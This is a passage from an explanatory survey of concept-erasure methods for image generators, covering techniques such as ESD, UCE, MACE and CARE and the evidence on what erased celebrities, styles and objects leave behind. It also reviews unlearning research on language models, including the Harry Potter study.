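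This target makes the model avoid whatever the name used to add. In the earlier idealized example, "Sherlock Holmes" made a pipe three times more likely relative to no pipe, before any guidance. After training with η = 1, the name would make a pipe three times less likely. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the odds of a pipe would then be about 1 to 3,800, even if half the pictures generated without a prompt had one. The coat, the fog and anything else associated with Holmes would also become less likely. ESD doesn't specify what the model should draw instead.

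The effect also depends on which layers the method trains. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh by training only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image, other artists' styles hardly changed. Training the other layers instead also removed parts of his style from pictures in other painters' styles. Gandikota and colleagues recommend training only the cross-attention layers to erase named styles. This leaves the information in the other layers about how his paintings look unchanged.

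Later methods apply the formula to models it wasn't designed for. *FADE* (2026) uses it to erase concepts from video models, and *Obliviate* (2026) adapts it to models that generate pictures token by token. For Liquid, one of these token-based models, strengths of 2 to 3 gave the best balance. For EMU3-Gen, another token-based model, stronger settings erased more but noticeably reduced picture quality.

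### Choosing what to draw instead

Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, redirect the name to a replacement concept, usually a broader category. They sent Grumpy Cat to "cat", Snoopy to "dog", Nemo to "fish" and R2D2 to "robot". A developer could send Mickey Mouse to "cartoon" in the same way. Training reduces the difference between two noise estimates for the same noisy picture:

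‖ε("a photo of a cat") − ε_new("a photo of Grumpy Cat")‖

ChatGPT wrote 200 prompts about cats, and the original model generated 1,000 pictures from them. The researchers then inserted "Grumpy" into the prompts and trained the model to respond to the edited prompts as it had to the originals. This took about five minutes per concept.

Redirection can also stop a name from triggering copies of a memorized photograph. Before the edit, 26.5 percent of the pictures generated for "Ann Graham Lotz" closely copied a memorized photograph of her. Kumari and colleagues redirected the prompt to reworded versions that rarely triggered the copy, and the share fell to zero. Across eight such prompts, the average share of close copies fell from 60.1 to 0.3 percent.

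Often no replacement is obviously right. Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* that "Barack Obama" could become "person", "African American" or "U.S. president". With "person", the model fills in a default face, which brings back the bias toward young and often White faces described earlier. "U.S. president" preserves more of what the user probably wanted, but it might produce another president's face. Kumari and colleagues found that both a particular breed and the whole cat family worked as replacements for Grumpy Cat, but we can infer little from this about people, for whom the choice of replacement affects apparent race and gender.

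Chatthee and colleagues leave this choice to the user and limit how far the edit goes. Their training pushes the name's representation away from its old position until the similarity between the two falls below a set threshold, while keeping the name's similarity to the replacement at 40 percent or more of its original value. They use a percentage because that original value varies widely, from 0.13 to 0.88 for 50 celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.4. A fixed minimum would be too strict for some names and too loose for others.

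Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, avoid the choice by subtracting the name from the prompt. If both embeddings have length one, the remainder is

prompt − (prompt · name) × name

Subtracting the part of the encoded prompt "Sherlock Holmes eating breakfast" that points in the name's direction should leave roughly a breakfast. Training then moves the finished picture toward this remainder. The subtraction removes only that part, so a pipe could stay if the encoder represents it separately.

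### Calculating the edit in one step

Cross-attention uses two matrices in each layer to turn text vectors into keys and values. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, change those matrices directly, without training. Their method, UCE, looks for the new matrix W that minimizes

Σ ‖W c − W_old c*‖² + Σ ‖W p − W_old p‖²

The first sum penalizes differences between the new matrix's output for each name c to be erased and the old matrix's output for its replacement c*, for example "art" for the artist Kelly McKernan. The second sum penalizes changes in the output for a list of concepts p to preserve. This least-squares problem has an exact solution, so the edit takes less than a minute.

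The researchers tested the method's limits with 1,000 artists, erasing different numbers of them and putting the rest on the list to preserve. They measured how well pictures matched ordinary captions with a CLIP score, the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of a picture and a text, multiplied by 100. The score fell from 31.3 before any edit to 30.1 after 100 erasures, 21.1 after 500 and 16.8 after 1,000. *Empty SPACE* (2026) repeats the same basic calculation in small steps to produce a matrix with many zeros.

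### A worked edit in two dimensions

A tiny example shows how an edit can affect the wrong things. Suppose each text vector has only two numbers, and the original matrix is the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged. The name is at (1, 0) and its replacement at (0, 1). We want to send the name to the replacement while changing the matrix as little as possible, measured by the sum of the squared changes to its entries. UCE's predecessor, TIME, included a penalty of this kind. The answer is

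W = [0 0; 1 1]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. With this matrix, any text vector x moves by

shift = (name · x) × (replacement − name)

so the overlap between x and the name alone determines how far x moves.

| Text | Before | After | Share of the name's shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100% |
| A neighbor, such as another actor | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | 80% |
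| A description of the same person | (0.3, 0.95) | (0, 1.25) | 30% |
| The replacement | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0% |

The edit moves the neighbor, a different person, most of the way, but moves the description much less, even though the description should produce the erased person's face. One edit can therefore harm a neighbor and miss a paraphrase. The example can't show what remains of the description because its two dimensions represent only the name and the replacement. A real text vector has hundreds of dimensions, so most of a description of Mario could lie along directions for mustaches, red caps and plumbing that the edit barely affects.

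UCE's second sum can protect the neighbor. If we add (0.8, 0.6) to the list of concepts to preserve, the only matrix that meets both demands exactly is

W = [0 1.33; 1 −0.33]

The neighbor now stays where it was, but the replacement moves from (0, 1) to (1.33, −0.33), close to the direction of the erased name. If the replacement were "man", a request for any man might now produce the person we wanted to remove. Protecting the neighbor damaged the replacement, which nobody had listed for protection. A matrix with more dimensions can satisfy many more constraints at once, but no list of protected concepts can include everyone the model can draw.

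### One hundred celebrities

*MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for erasing up to 100 concepts. When the concepts are people, erasing them one after another tends to undo earlier erasures, and training on all of them at once makes the edits interfere with each other. MACE avoids both problems by preparing a separate edit for each person and then combining the edits.

When Lu and colleagues replaced the vector for "puppy" with the end marker's vector, the model still drew a puppy. This fits the finding that much of a name's influence reaches the picture through the padding. MACE therefore first solves a least-squares problem like UCE's for the words around the name, so that the model treats "photo" in "a photo of Bill Clinton" as it would in "a photo of a person".

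MACE next deals with the name itself. The original model generates eight pictures of the person, and segmentation software marks where the person appears in each. MACE then trains a small add-on to the cross-attention matrices that reduces the attention between the name and that area. Most of this training uses pictures with moderate or low noise, because a face has no clear identity in the early, noisy steps. Portraits of Paul Walker and Paul Wesley both begin as a vague outline that could be anyone, so changing those steps to erase one man could damage portraits of the other.

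Finally, MACE solves another least-squares problem to find one matrix that reproduces each add-on's effect on its own name. Averaging the add-ons worked less well because they interfered with each other.

*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared all four methods on celebrities. The researchers used the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, a face-recognition program, to count how often its top match was the person named in the prompt. A good method should score low for erased celebrities and high for the 100 others.

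| Method | 10 erased: recognized | Others: recognized | 100 erased: recognized | Others: recognized | Time for 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 94.4% | 97.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% | |
| ESD | 9.8% | 34.9% | 18.8% | 24.2% | 30 minutes |
| Redirection | 25.5% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 11.1% | 90 minutes |
| UCE | 2.5% | 90.9% | 58.7% | 76.8% | 2 seconds |
| MACE | 1.9% | 96.7% | 8.0% | 91.6% | 30 minutes |

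Redirection has the lowest recognition rate for the 100 erased people, but it also makes nearly everyone else unrecognizable. UCE has the opposite problem, since more than half of its pictures of the erased people still show them. Only MACE does well on both measures at this scale. The comparison is slightly unfair to ESD and redirection, whose developers had tested them on far fewer concepts at once.

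### Varied prompts instead of one keyword

Most of these methods identify a person by a name or a short phrase such as "a photo of Henry Cavill". Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Concept is More Than a Word*, replaced that single prompt with about 20 variations for each person. For example, they trained the model to treat "a photo of Henry Cavill waving" like "a photo of a man waving". They used a language model to generate the contexts, and kept only prompts that reliably produced the right person in the unedited model.

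The researchers added this change to five existing methods and used each to erase ten celebrities. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, rated how closely each picture resembled the person on a scale from 0 to 4, and they converted the ratings to percentages. The table also includes 15 celebrities whom the edit should not have affected.

| Method | Erased, one keyword | Erased, varied | Others, one keyword | Others, varied |
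|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.8 | 5.5 | 31.7 | 46.2 |
| UCE | 4.5 | 2.8 | 31.4 | 24.4 |
| AP | 13.6 | 6.1 | 15.0 | 51.2 |
| AGE | 18.8 | 12.6 | 7.0 | 12.6 |
| ACE | 29.5 | 13.5 | 76.7 | 75.1 |

All five methods erased more with varied prompts, and three also preserved other people better. UCE preserved them less well, and ACE slightly less well, although Pham and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. When they erased Mario, varied prompts made UCE and ACE erase him less thoroughly. Closed-form edits needed a different version of this approach, because erasing a whole prompt would also have erased "waving". For UCE, the researchers mixed 0.1 percent of related concepts, such as "an actor", into the vectors for the name.

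In tests with Henry Cavill, moderately detailed prompts worked best. More detailed prompts, in which he jogged across a bridge at dawn beside another man, weakened the edit, probably because much of the picture was unrelated to him.

The celebrity training prompts that Pham and colleagues print train the model to replace Cavill when he is waving or smiling, but all of them contain the name, and none only describes him. In the two-dimensional example, varied prompts should help more with neighbors than with paraphrases.

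UCE's scores also depend heavily on the setup. After UCE erased ten celebrities, Sun and colleagues could still recognize other celebrities in 91 percent of pictures. In Pham and colleagues' test, however, other celebrities scored only 31 out of 100 for resemblance. The two tests used different judges and different celebrities, and may have used different lists of concepts to preserve, so neither number describes UCE in general.

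In GRACE, Gong and colleagues use varied prompts to find the directions along which a concept changes the model's internal features. They then train small add-ons to work mainly along those directions. During generation, the add-ons have a strong effect only when the features point along those directions. GRACE's scores for how well pictures match the erased concept are 4.55 percent lower than the average of five other methods, and its scores for unwanted changes are 52.14 percent lower. However, one poor method can raise an average considerably, which makes it an easy comparison.

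### Rotating the matrix

UCE and similar methods add an update to the original weight matrix. Sun and colleagues instead multiply the matrix by an orthogonal one, which rotates or reflects vectors but preserves their lengths and the angles between them. They chose this approach after three small tests with the prompt "cat". Halving the size of the weights hardly affected the cat. Rotating all the units in a layer together slightly changed what the picture showed, while rotating each unit independently ruined the picture. They concluded that a concept depends mainly on the directions of the units' weights, and picture quality on the angles between those directions.

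Keeping the angles has a drawback. In the two-dimensional example, the name and its replacement are at right angles, and an orthogonal edit has to keep them that way, so it can't move the name exactly onto the replacement without also moving the replacement. Sun and colleagues list a related limitation, that pictures may show something between the erased concept and its replacement.

When erasing many names at once, the method no longer matches each name to its own replacement. It treats all the erased names as one region of the space and all the replacements as another, and looks for a rotation that reduces the part of the first region that lies outside the second. Each concept on the preservation list still has its own term in the calculation. With 100 celebrities erased, the detector recognized the erased people in 3.4 percent of pictures and the others in 94.4 percent. The edit took 4.3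 seconds.

These are the best combined results in their comparison, but the rotation may not account for most of the improvement. When Sun and colleagues used a rotation but matched each name to its own replacement, the two rates were 7.6 and 91.4 percent, about the same as for MACE. SPEED, a 2025 method that adds to the matrix as UCE does, achieved 5.2 and 92.7 percent. The improvement over SPEED therefore seems to come from treating the names as a group, and it's unclear whether an additive edit with the same goal would do as well.

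### Separating one person from faces in general

When a prompt names Bruce Lee, a generative model produces his distinctive features along with eyes, skin and everything else that faces share. An edit that removes all of this will damage the model's depictions of other people's faces. In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) try to remove only what distinguishes him.

Their method, CARE, works on the values in cross-attention while the picture forms and leaves the model's weights unchanged. An earlier method, AdaVD, takes the value vector t that the erased name produces and removes that direction from the values for the current prompt. CARE first adjusts the direction using a small set of other people:

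d = (BᵀB / M + γI)⁻¹ t

Each row of B is the value vector for one of M other people, γ is a positive number, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse shrinks directions in which the other people have large values and keeps directions specific to the erased person. A gate limits the removal to prompts whose values resemble t.

Suppose each person's vector has two numbers, the first for what all faces share and the second for what is special about Bruce Lee. His vector is (0.8, 0.6), and the other people's vectors are all (1, 0). With γ = 0.2, the adjusted direction is (0.8/1.2, 0.6/0.2), or about (0.67, 3), which points mostly toward what is special about him. If the gate is fully open, removing the unadjusted direction from an ordinary face at (1, 0) leaves only 0.36 of the shared part, while removing the adjusted direction leaves 0.95.

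For Bruce Lee, Upman and colleagues report a CLIP score between the pictures and the prompt. A lower score means the pictures match his name less well. For other people, they report FID, which compares two sets of pictures using features from an image-recognition network. A low FID means the edited model's pictures of someone are, as a group, close to the original model's.

| Method | Bruce Lee, CLIP score | Marilyn Monroe, FID | Tom Cruise, FID |
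|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 30.77 | | |
| Redirection | 31.35 | 57.79 | 53.53 |
| MACE | 25.04 | 74.80 | 71.20 |
| AdaVD | 20.67 | 6.68 | 13.11 |
| CARE | 18.42 | 3.29 | 5.89 |

CARE did better than AdaVD on all three scores. The gains were less consistent for Melania Trump. Her CLIP score fell from 23.28 with AdaVD to 21.90 with CARE, but the FID for Anne Hathaway rose slightly, from 6.52 to 6.85. Upman and colleagues suggest that some people are harder to separate from the faces that the method should preserve.

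Neither score measures whether a viewer would recognize the person. A picture of an empty room would have a low CLIP score for "Bruce Lee", and FID can rise when poses or backgrounds change, even if the face stays right. With MACE, for example, pictures of Marilyn Monroe have a high FID, but their CLIP score for her name is slightly higher than before the edit (28.13 against 27.70). The baseline scores also come from AdaVD's published evaluation. They suggest that redirection failed completely on Bruce Lee, although Sun and colleagues found that it removed most of the pictures of ten celebrities.

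In tests by Upman and colleagues, γ behaved more like an on-off switch than the adjustable trade-off between erasing and preserving that they describe. In a smaller run, Bruce Lee's CLIP score was 30.01 at γ = 0.10, close to the score with no edit, but 17.19 at γ = 0.20 and 17.65 at γ = 1. When the researchers chose other people closely related to the target, the score rose to 22.88, because the method then protected some of the features it was supposed to remove.

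CARE adds only 0.7 percent to the time it takes to generate a picture. However, because it doesn't change the model's weights, anyone running the model on their own computer can turn it off. It is therefore suitable for an online service, but in a public model it has the same weakness as a filter.

### Erasure in newer image models

FLUX has no separate cross-attention step, so these methods must be adapted to it. Sun and colleagues edit other layers that process text, and show that their method can remove Elon Musk. Chatthee and colleagues erased Barack Obama, Van Gogh and Mickey Mouse from FLUX. Software still detected these concepts 1 percent of the time with their method, 33 percent with UCE and 0 percent with ESD. But ESD changed other concepts far more, scoring 1,512 on a measure similar to FID, compared with 268 for UCE and 240 for their method. Three concepts are too few to rank the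 methods.

In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) replace a layer that connects the text encoder to the image generator in Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and Infinity. The replacement network produces nearly the same output but separates the text into individual features. They then disable the features for the unwanted concept. On FLUX, this removed styles up to 21 percentage points more accurately than the methods they compared it with.

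Kumar and colleagues describe the change as permanent because the new layer is part of the model and the generator can't work without it. The original weights of FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 are public, though, so a user could put the old layer back. The protection is stronger if a developer makes the edit before releasing a model, although Kumari and colleagues note that someone with the weights can still train the concept back into an edited model. Kumar and colleagues tested their method on artistic styles and objects, so it is still unclear whether it can remove one person's face without affecting similar faces.

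## What remains after erasure and what is damaged

Developers usually test whether they have erased a concept from a model by prompting it with the concept's name. This doesn't show whether the model can still draw the concept from a description, or whether the edit damaged similar concepts. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) checked for both problems in *EMMA*. They erased 206 concepts: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artists' styles, 30 brand logos and seven kinds of unsafe content. Their 13 measures cover erasure, retention of other concepts, computing requirements, picture quality and social bias.

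They tested ESD, UCE, MACE, Kumari and colleagues' redirection method, and Forget-Me-Not, which trains a model to give almost no attention to the erased name. They applied Forget-Me-Not to Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the other four methods to version 1.4.

### Names, nicknames and descriptions

Wei and colleagues asked for each concept by name, then by synonyms and nicknames (such as "kitten" for a cat), and finally by short and long descriptions that avoided the name. ChatGPT wrote the nicknames and descriptions, including one of a dog as a loyal companion with a wagging tail.

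They generated 30 pictures per prompt and used recognition software to look for the concept. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the software still found it, calculated as 100 minus the published erasure score.

| Concepts | Model | Name | Nickname | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | No edit | 89.7 | | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| | ESD | 3.2 | | 0.8 | 2.1 |
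| | UCE | 0.3 | | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| | MACE | 2.7 | | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Styles | No edit | 67.8 | | 18.6 | 10.9 |
| | ESD | 1.7 | | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| | UCE | 4.7 | | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| | MACE | 3.6 | | 11.6 | 6.9 |
| Logos | No edit | 42.7 | 15.2 | 20.0 | 15.8 |
| | ESD | 9.9 | 7.1 | 14.7 | 10.8 |
| | UCE | 6.4 | 5.4 | 13.8 | 11.5 |
| | MACE | 10.2 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 10.5 |
| Objects | No edit | 94.3 | 59.1 | 70.7 | 76.8 |
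| | ESD | 10.3 | 17.9 | 32.4 | 38.3 |
| | UCE | 17.4 | 19.9 | 22.0 | 26.2 |
| | MACE | 1.4 | 9.5 | 23.6 | 29.5 |

The leakage is clearest with objects. After MACE erased an object, its name almost never produced it, but a long description still produced it in nearly 30 percent of pictures. The other two methods did little to block even the names. Celebrities' names still produced the right face in 29 percent of pictures after redirection and 78 percent after Forget-Me-Not.

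The unedited model could hardly draw anyone from a description, so the low figures for described celebrities are not evidence of successful erasure. The descriptions were good enough for people to recognize the celebrities. Four English speakers chose the right one from five options 93 percent of the time, though choosing from a list is easier than guessing unaided. Yang and colleagues found that newer image models, SDXL and DALL-E 3, can do more with a description, so a test of whether descriptions can still produce erased people should start from such a model.

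For styles and logos, it helps to compare each rate with the unedited model's:

share removed = 1 − (rate after the edit) / (rate before the edit)

MACE cut the rate at which styles appeared from 67.8 to 3.6 percent when prompts named them, a 95 percent reduction. For short descriptions, the rate fell only from 18.6 to 11.6 percent, a 38 percent reduction. UCE removed 85 percent of the logos requested by name and 31 percent of those described briefly. It left described logos in 13.8 percent of pictures, but the unedited model drew them in only 20 percent. The true share removed could be somewhat higher, because any false alarms by the detection software count in the rates both before and after editing.

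One would expect this pattern from edits that act mainly on the name, since a description may overlap with it only slightly. But Wei and colleagues didn't test nicknames for celebrities or artists, on the grounds that proper nouns lack synonyms. Many famous people do have nicknames, such as "King of Pop" for Michael Jackson, and an edit aimed at his name might not affect that phrase.

The recognition software also limits how closely the methods can be compared. For four objects, the researchers compared its labels with ones they assigned by hand, scoring the overlap from 0 to 1. The overlap was 0.97 for the unedited model's pictures but only about 0.68 for the edited models' pictures, which often show fragments or odd mixtures.

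### Which other concepts suffer

To measure collateral damage, Wei and colleagues asked each edited model for pictures of other concepts of the same type. They picked some of these concepts at random and took others from ChatGPT's list of concepts similar to the erased one. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which the software recognized the requested concept.

| Concepts | No edit | ESD | UCE | MACE |
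|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random objects | 94.4 | 87.8 | 93.4 | 91.6 |
| Similar objects | 94.5 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 79.4 |
| Random celebrities | 78.7 | 78.1 | 86.6 | 89.9 |
| Similar celebrities | 82.2 | 68.6 | 81.4 | 89.5 |
| Random styles | 67.5 | 31.3 | 39.7 | 62.4 |
| Similar styles | 68.7 | 20.0 | 30.2 | 58.1 |
| Random logos | 43.5 | 31.1 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Similar logos | 39.2 | 27.1 | 33.3 | 34.7 |

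All three methods impaired images of objects similar to the erased one more than images of random objects. Erasing "bicycle" made motorbikes harder to draw, and after some methods erased "apple", a request for an orange often produced orange-colored pictures without the fruit.

Styles suffered most, and the damage extended beyond similar painters. After ESD erased one artist, the software recognized randomly chosen artists less than half as often as before. Gandikota and colleagues had reported that other artists' styles hardly changed when they erased Van Gogh with ESD, so their result may not hold across many artists. After most of the methods erased Claude Monet, the model also failed to produce the style of Camille Pissarro, another Impressionist.

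For logos, similarity seems to have made no difference. The unedited model already drew the similar logos 4.3 percentage points less often than the random ones, and that gap stayed about the same after ESD and UCE and shrank after MACE.

The celebrity figures are harder to trust. UCE and MACE appear to have made randomly chosen celebrities easier to recognize, and there is no obvious reason why erasing one person should do that. The methods run on different code, which may have changed the pictures independently of the erasure. The similar people were also chosen loosely. Those for the comedian Aziz Ansari included Jackie Chan, so the test may understate the damage to people who really look like the erased person.

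Choosing a better replacement concept might reduce collateral damage. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that sending every erased concept to one generic replacement ignores how concepts affect each other. Their method, AGE, picks a replacement for each concept, and they report that it preserves unrelated concepts much better than earlier methods. In Pham and colleagues' celebrity test, however, AGE preserved other people poorly.

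### Changes in gender and ethnicity

Erasing a cat or a logo can also change which people a model draws. Wei and colleagues used sets of prompts that differed only in one word, such as "a person", "a woman" or "a man" walking down a street with an umbrella. They then calculated

gender bias = average of [similarity(person, man) − similarity(person, woman)]

where each similarity compares the pictures from two prompts. A positive score means that the pictures of "a person" look more like the pictures of men. The scores for ethnicity work the same way, with White people in place of men and Black or Asian people in place of women.

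With CLIP as the measure of similarity, the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.005 for gender, 0.031 for White over Black people and 0.021 for White over Asian people. ESD raised the gender score to between 0.007 and 0.014, depending on the type of concept erased. The paper states that ESD consistently amplified ethnic bias as well, but in its results the score for White over Black people fell to between 0.024 and 0.028, and the score for White over Asian people stayed the same or fell.

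Results for UCE, MACE and redirection were mixed. After UCE erased objects, for example, the score for White over Black people rose to 0.039, while the gender score rose only to 0.007. Forget-Me-Not lowered all three scores, but it started from Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose scores were already much higher.

These averages are small, and the researchers give no margins of error for them. The change is easy to see in some individual cases, though. For example, after ESD erased "cat", pictures of people riding an elephant looked clearly more like the pictures of men than before. So erasure can shift the default person, but the evidence doesn't establish that it usually makes the bias worse.

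The test also does not show who appears when someone types the erased name. A name redirected to "person" could bring up the model's default face. Measuring that would require generating pictures from the erased names.

### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025; a different team from MACE's) distinguishes two ways an edit can work. In guidance-based avoidance, the prompt no longer leads the model to the concept, but the model could still draw it. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes the model unlikely to draw the concept, whatever the prompt.

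The researchers compared seven erasure methods in Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects and three painters' styles. In one test, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model ran the rest. The table shows how often a classifier found the erased concept, and how often it recognized unrelated concepts when the researchers requested those instead.

| Method | Erased concept, by name | Erased concept, begun by the original model | Unrelated concepts |
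|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

All six methods look successful when the prompt contains the name. But the model edited with UCE still completed most of the pictures that the original model had begun, while the model edited with gradient ascent, which trains it to make the concept less probable, completed almost none. Lu and colleagues also found that optimized inputs can bring back many erased concepts, especially after edits such as UCE.

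The more thorough methods did more damage to unrelated concepts, which were recognizable only about half the time after gradient ascent or STEREO, compared with three quarters after UCE. A developer who wants a concept erased under every condition may therefore have to accept a model that generates other concepts less reliably.

The two categories are less distinct than their names suggest. The task-vector method trains a model to draw the concept better, then moves its weights in the opposite direction. It scored well in the table, but when the researchers covered part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*, the edited model filled in the covered part recognizably. The surrounding brushwork helps a model a lot, so this may show an ability to continue a visible pattern more than a memory of the painting.

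Lu and colleagues also point out that nobody has settled what a perfect erasure should remove. If a developer erases Van Gogh's style, it isn't clear whether the related style of Edvard Munch should go too, so losing Munch's style could count as either thorough removal or collateral damage.

### What happens when the missing activity returns

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei et al., 2026) keeps the prompts unchanged and intervenes inside the edited model. Its method, SAE-Audit, compares the original model's activity for matched prompts, such as the same scene with a cat or a dog. It then uses a sparse autoencoder to find about 30 features whose response to the concept weakened after the edit. While the edited model generates new scenes, the researchers add the original model's response on those features.

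They tried this with six erasure methods and 13 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. For seven of the concepts, the table shows the share of pictures in which a detector found the erased concept. Blanks mark combinations they could not test, mostly because too few prompts met their conditions.

| Concept | ESD, cross-attention only | ESD, other layers | UCE | SPEED | MACE | SDErasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
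| Bicycle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Cat | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Seurat | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.78 | | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Monet | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stormtrooper | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.35 | | 0.31 | |
| Spider-Man | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.55 | | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Pikachu | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

Shi and colleagues counted a concept as recovered if it appeared at least 20 percentage points more often than with randomly chosen features and passed a statistical test. Objects and nudity were recovered in 26 of 28 combinations, but styles, characters and logos were recovered in only 14 of 39. All five style recoveries involved Georges Seurat, whose dotted technique may be easy for a detector to confuse with pointillism in general.

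These figures are optimistic because the researchers ran every test with two rules for choosing where to intervene, and the table shows only the stronger result. Across all the concepts, 40 of 67 combinations passed under at least one rule, but only 22 passed under the first and 37 under the second.

The detector can also find a concept in a picture that shows it poorly. In all four combinations where bicycles scored 1.00, repeated bicycle frames replaced the person described in the prompt. In a new test with cats erased by UCE, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures (about 15 percent), far below the original 76 percent, though random features produced none. Human raters judged that 10 of 20 pictures in another sample showed both a cat and the requested scene, compared with 1 of 20 for random features.

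### Why the test can't settle the question

Recovery doesn't prove that the edited model had kept the concept, because the researchers supplied information from the original model. Suppose an edit had removed everything specific to bicycles but left wheels, metal tubes and handlebars. Adding the original model's activity in response to "bicycle" might be enough to assemble those parts into a bicycle. Shi and colleagues found that the added activity could produce a concept even when the prompt didn't mention it, which shows that the activity carries a lot of information about the concept.

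A concept may remain in the model even when recovery fails, because the researchers tested only these features, added at these places and strengths. When they added the overall difference in activity instead of a few selected features, the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Ernst Ludwig Kirchner returned in some edited models. The row of zeros for Monet therefore reflects the test as well as the erasure.

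An ideal comparison would use a model trained on data without bicycles. But a separately trained network arranges its internal activity differently, so the original model's responses would probably be meaningless in it. Lu and colleagues' test with half-finished pictures has a similar weakness, because the original model has already produced the rough shape.

### Removing Harry Potter from a language model

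Researchers have had the same difficulty with text, where they usually call erasure "unlearning". *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) tried to make Meta's Llama 2 7B chat model behave as if it had never been trained on the Harry Potter books. The edit took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for the original training.

Training the model not to predict the text of the Harry Potter books works badly. In the sentence "Hello. My name is Harry", it would discourage a normal continuation of "my name is". In a sentence about Harry's best friends, it might lower the probability of "Ron" but raise that of "Hermione". Eldan and Russinovich instead looked for the word that a model without the books would have predicted.

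To find it, they first trained a copy of the model further on the books. Words whose scores rose in this copy were probably specific to Harry Potter, so they lowered those scores:

generic score = original score − 5 × max(0, further-trained score − original score)

Suppose "Ron" scores 10 in the original model and 12 in the copy, while "Tom" scores 7 in both. The generic score for "Ron" is 10 − 5 × 2 = 0, so "Tom" becomes the preferred word.

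This fails when the original model already predicts "Ron" so strongly that further training barely changes the score. The researchers therefore also used GPT-4 to list about 1,500 expressions from the books and give each an ordinary substitute, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They recorded what the model predicted after the substituted text, combined those predictions with the formula above, and trained the model to make the resulting predictions after the original text. They wanted to break the links between Harry Potter and things like magic or Hogwarts without removing the name itself.

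When asked who Harry Potter is, the edited model described a British actor, writer and director. It identified his two best friends as a talking cat and a dragon. Its score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while its results on general tests fell only slightly. But some links survived. The model still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools, though it attributed the school to a nonexistent "Harry Hex" series. Eldan and Russinovich published the model and invited others to look for more surviving links.

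### What later tests found

Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, asked the published model ten questions, and two of the answers named Harry Potter. One correctly connected "muggle" with the series but credited the books to Terry Pratchett. In a later question, Shostack mentioned a man who found life difficult because his name was Harry Potter, and the model explained that he shared it with J.K. Rowling's famous character. The test was small and informal, but it disproved the claim that the edit had effectively erased the model's ability to recall Harry Potter.

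*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested the model more systematically. The model still scored much lower than the original on Eldan and Russinovich's measure of familiarity with the books, but it answered trivia questions about as well, and short-answer questions slightly better. For easy questions, the researchers could also read the correct answer from its internal activity as accurately as from the original's.

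The two kinds of test probably disagree because the familiarity score is higher for text full of terms from the books, and the edit trained the model to avoid those terms. A trivia question can include those terms, so the model only has to supply the connection between them.

Lynch and colleagues also found that the edit had unintentionally reduced the model's familiarity with English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films. The original study's general tests could not detect losses in topics so close to the one targeted for erasure.

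Evidence from other languages is mixed. Lynch and colleagues found that the edited model stayed less familiar with the books when prompted in Spanish and Russian, although the original model also did poorly in those languages. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) gives examples in which unlearning seemed successful, but the model still gave correct facts when asked simple questions in Russian. A few examples can show that some knowledge remains, but not how often it appears.

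### Unlearning a named person in 2025 and 2026

Recent research has moved from erasing books to erasing people, and incomplete erasure remains a problem. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) cites 2025 work showing that many methods meant to remove everything about a person mostly remove the facts on a prepared list. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) found that editing facts about Jackie Chan one at a time made the model forget him only partially, because the separate edits pushed it in inconsistent directions. Tests have become stricter in response. For example, *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) tests whether a model has forgotten a person by using prompts with aliases, descriptions or a blank in place of the name.

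In *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026), each question describes a person by one fact instead of by name, and the model must choose which of several other facts is about the same person. Even models that have not unlearned anything do worse on these questions than on ones that include the name. For lesser-known actors, removing the name lowered accuracy by 20.6 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 16.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

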